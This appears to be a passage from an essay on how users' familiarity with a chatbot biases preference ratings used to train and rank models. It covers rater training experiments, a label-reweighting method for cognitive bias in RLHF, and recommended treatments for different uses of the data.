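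Recruiting people who have never used a chatbot avoids the effect of past use, but they soon become familiar with chatbots and may be easier to mislead. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, chatting with an AI moved people away from their initial leaning, but it moved those who rarely used AI tools less. One explanation is that infrequent users don't allow enough for a chatbot's tendency to agree with them.

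Training raters can change how they judge, at least in simple settings. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues asked people to compare routes in a driving game that gave points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. They taught some participants to judge a route by its total points, and others by how close its moves came to the best possible ones. People's choices then closely followed the rule they had learned. In a follow-up where participants had to apply their training in a new setting, training on one of the rules had no effect, possibly because that rule was tiring to apply.

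That experiment didn't test whether people can ignore a familiar style, which is probably harder than applying a rule about points. People can't easily correct for the influence of familiarity if they don't notice it. A more specific question, such as "Which answer has fewer errors?", may help more than a warning about bias. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that rewording the question changed judgments in some settings but not others.

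### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, corrected labels during training. An AI judge estimated the probability, D, that a rater's chosen answer reflected a cognitive bias. The researchers turned this into a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the level of suspicion, D, at which a label loses half its weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls around that point. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a label with D at 0.2 has a weight of 0.95, while one with D at 0.8 has a weight of 0.05. The weight multiplies the gap between the two answers' scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. When the weight is close to zero, the formula gives nearly even odds whatever the scores are, so the reward model learns little from that label.

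Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke errors such as the gambler's fallacy. They simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The original model answered 42.4% of test questions correctly. Training with fixed weights lowered this to 1.8%, while training with the adjusted weights raised it to 67.6%. With five biased labels for every correct one, the method still reached 53.5%. Its score on a general test of truthfulness hardly changed.

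The results depended heavily on how accurately the judge identified each type of bias. For the 21 types it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the method improved the trained model's score by over 80 percentage points. For the four types with accuracy below 55%, the gain was at most 1 point.

Familiarity bias would be much harder to detect than these errors. Each test question had a best answer, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it was systematically wrong. To label such examples for familiarity, someone would already have to know what each rater would have preferred with a different history. The judge might itself favour predictable text. It could also discard good judgments, such as when a subscriber chooses GPT-5.5 Instant's answer, which has a familiar layout, because only that answer warns about rip currents.

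Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI override people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend their method as intended for situations where psychologists have long shown that people choose less rationally. That defence is weaker for familiarity, because preferring what one knows isn't always irrational.

### Should familiarity count?

Familiarity with an assistant has real benefits. Someone who knows where it puts the main point, how much detail it gives and which mistakes it tends to make can work faster and check its answers better. Affection can also be a good reason to prefer it. Bostrom and Ord point out that people who refuse to trade away a mug they have just been given may have become attached to it, in which case keeping it is not a mistake.

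The strongest case for leaving familiarity in the data is that existing users lose time when they switch models. Suppose someone loses five minutes a day for two weeks while learning how a new model behaves, or 70 minutes in total. They make up that time in 70 days if the model then saves them one minute a day, but in 210 days if it saves only 20 seconds. Bostrom and Ord argue that a change disrupts people once but benefits them permanently. However, GPT-5.5 stayed in ChatGPT for less than six months. If models are replaced that often, users may never make up the time they spent learning a slightly better one.

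However, this argument supports treating the loss of familiarity as a temporary drawback of switching, not as evidence that the old model is better. Most users would eventually learn the new one, and the checks for temporary effects can show how quickly. Familiarity is also weak evidence of accuracy or safety. In the four-week experiment, the warm and cold versions differed in how engaging people found them but not in how helpful, and the helpfulness ratings showed no clear sign of a difference emerging later. Someone choosing their first assistant does not benefit from other users' familiarity with a model's style.

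If use creates part of the preference, a company can raise its model's ratings by making it the default, then cite those ratings as a reason to keep it as the default. Continued attachment also does not prove that users benefit. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of their participants as increasingly sad when conversations ended, even though those participants liked the model less and less.

Bostrom and Ord argue that a person who decides for others should count those people's emotional reactions among the consequences, but should not treat anyone's liking for the status quo as the answer. A company replacing a model is deciding for its users, so it should give weight to what they would lose and judge separately whether the new model is better. How to treat familiarity therefore depends on what the company, or anyone else using the data, wants to know.

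| Use of the data | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|
| Deciding how to move existing users to a new model | Keep familiarity in, measure how fast it fades, and count it as a cost of switching |
| Adapting an assistant to one person | Keep it in, but offer that person other styles from time to time |
| Ranking models for the public | Record raters' usual assistants, and publish a balanced ranking beside the original |
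| Choosing a default for new users | Use a randomised exposure experiment, or newcomers if enough are available |
| Training a model for everyone | Balance the raters, ask specific questions, and reduce the weight of labels only where a tested method can identify the bias |
| Judging accuracy or safety | Test these directly, and use frozen models as a reference if ratings are compared over time |

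Training calls for more caution than ranking because it can turn a small bias in the labels, or a small error in correcting them, into a large bias in the model. Before applying a correction to a model that millions of people will use, a developer could train two small models, one on the original labels and one on the corrected labels, and have raters who have used neither model compare them.
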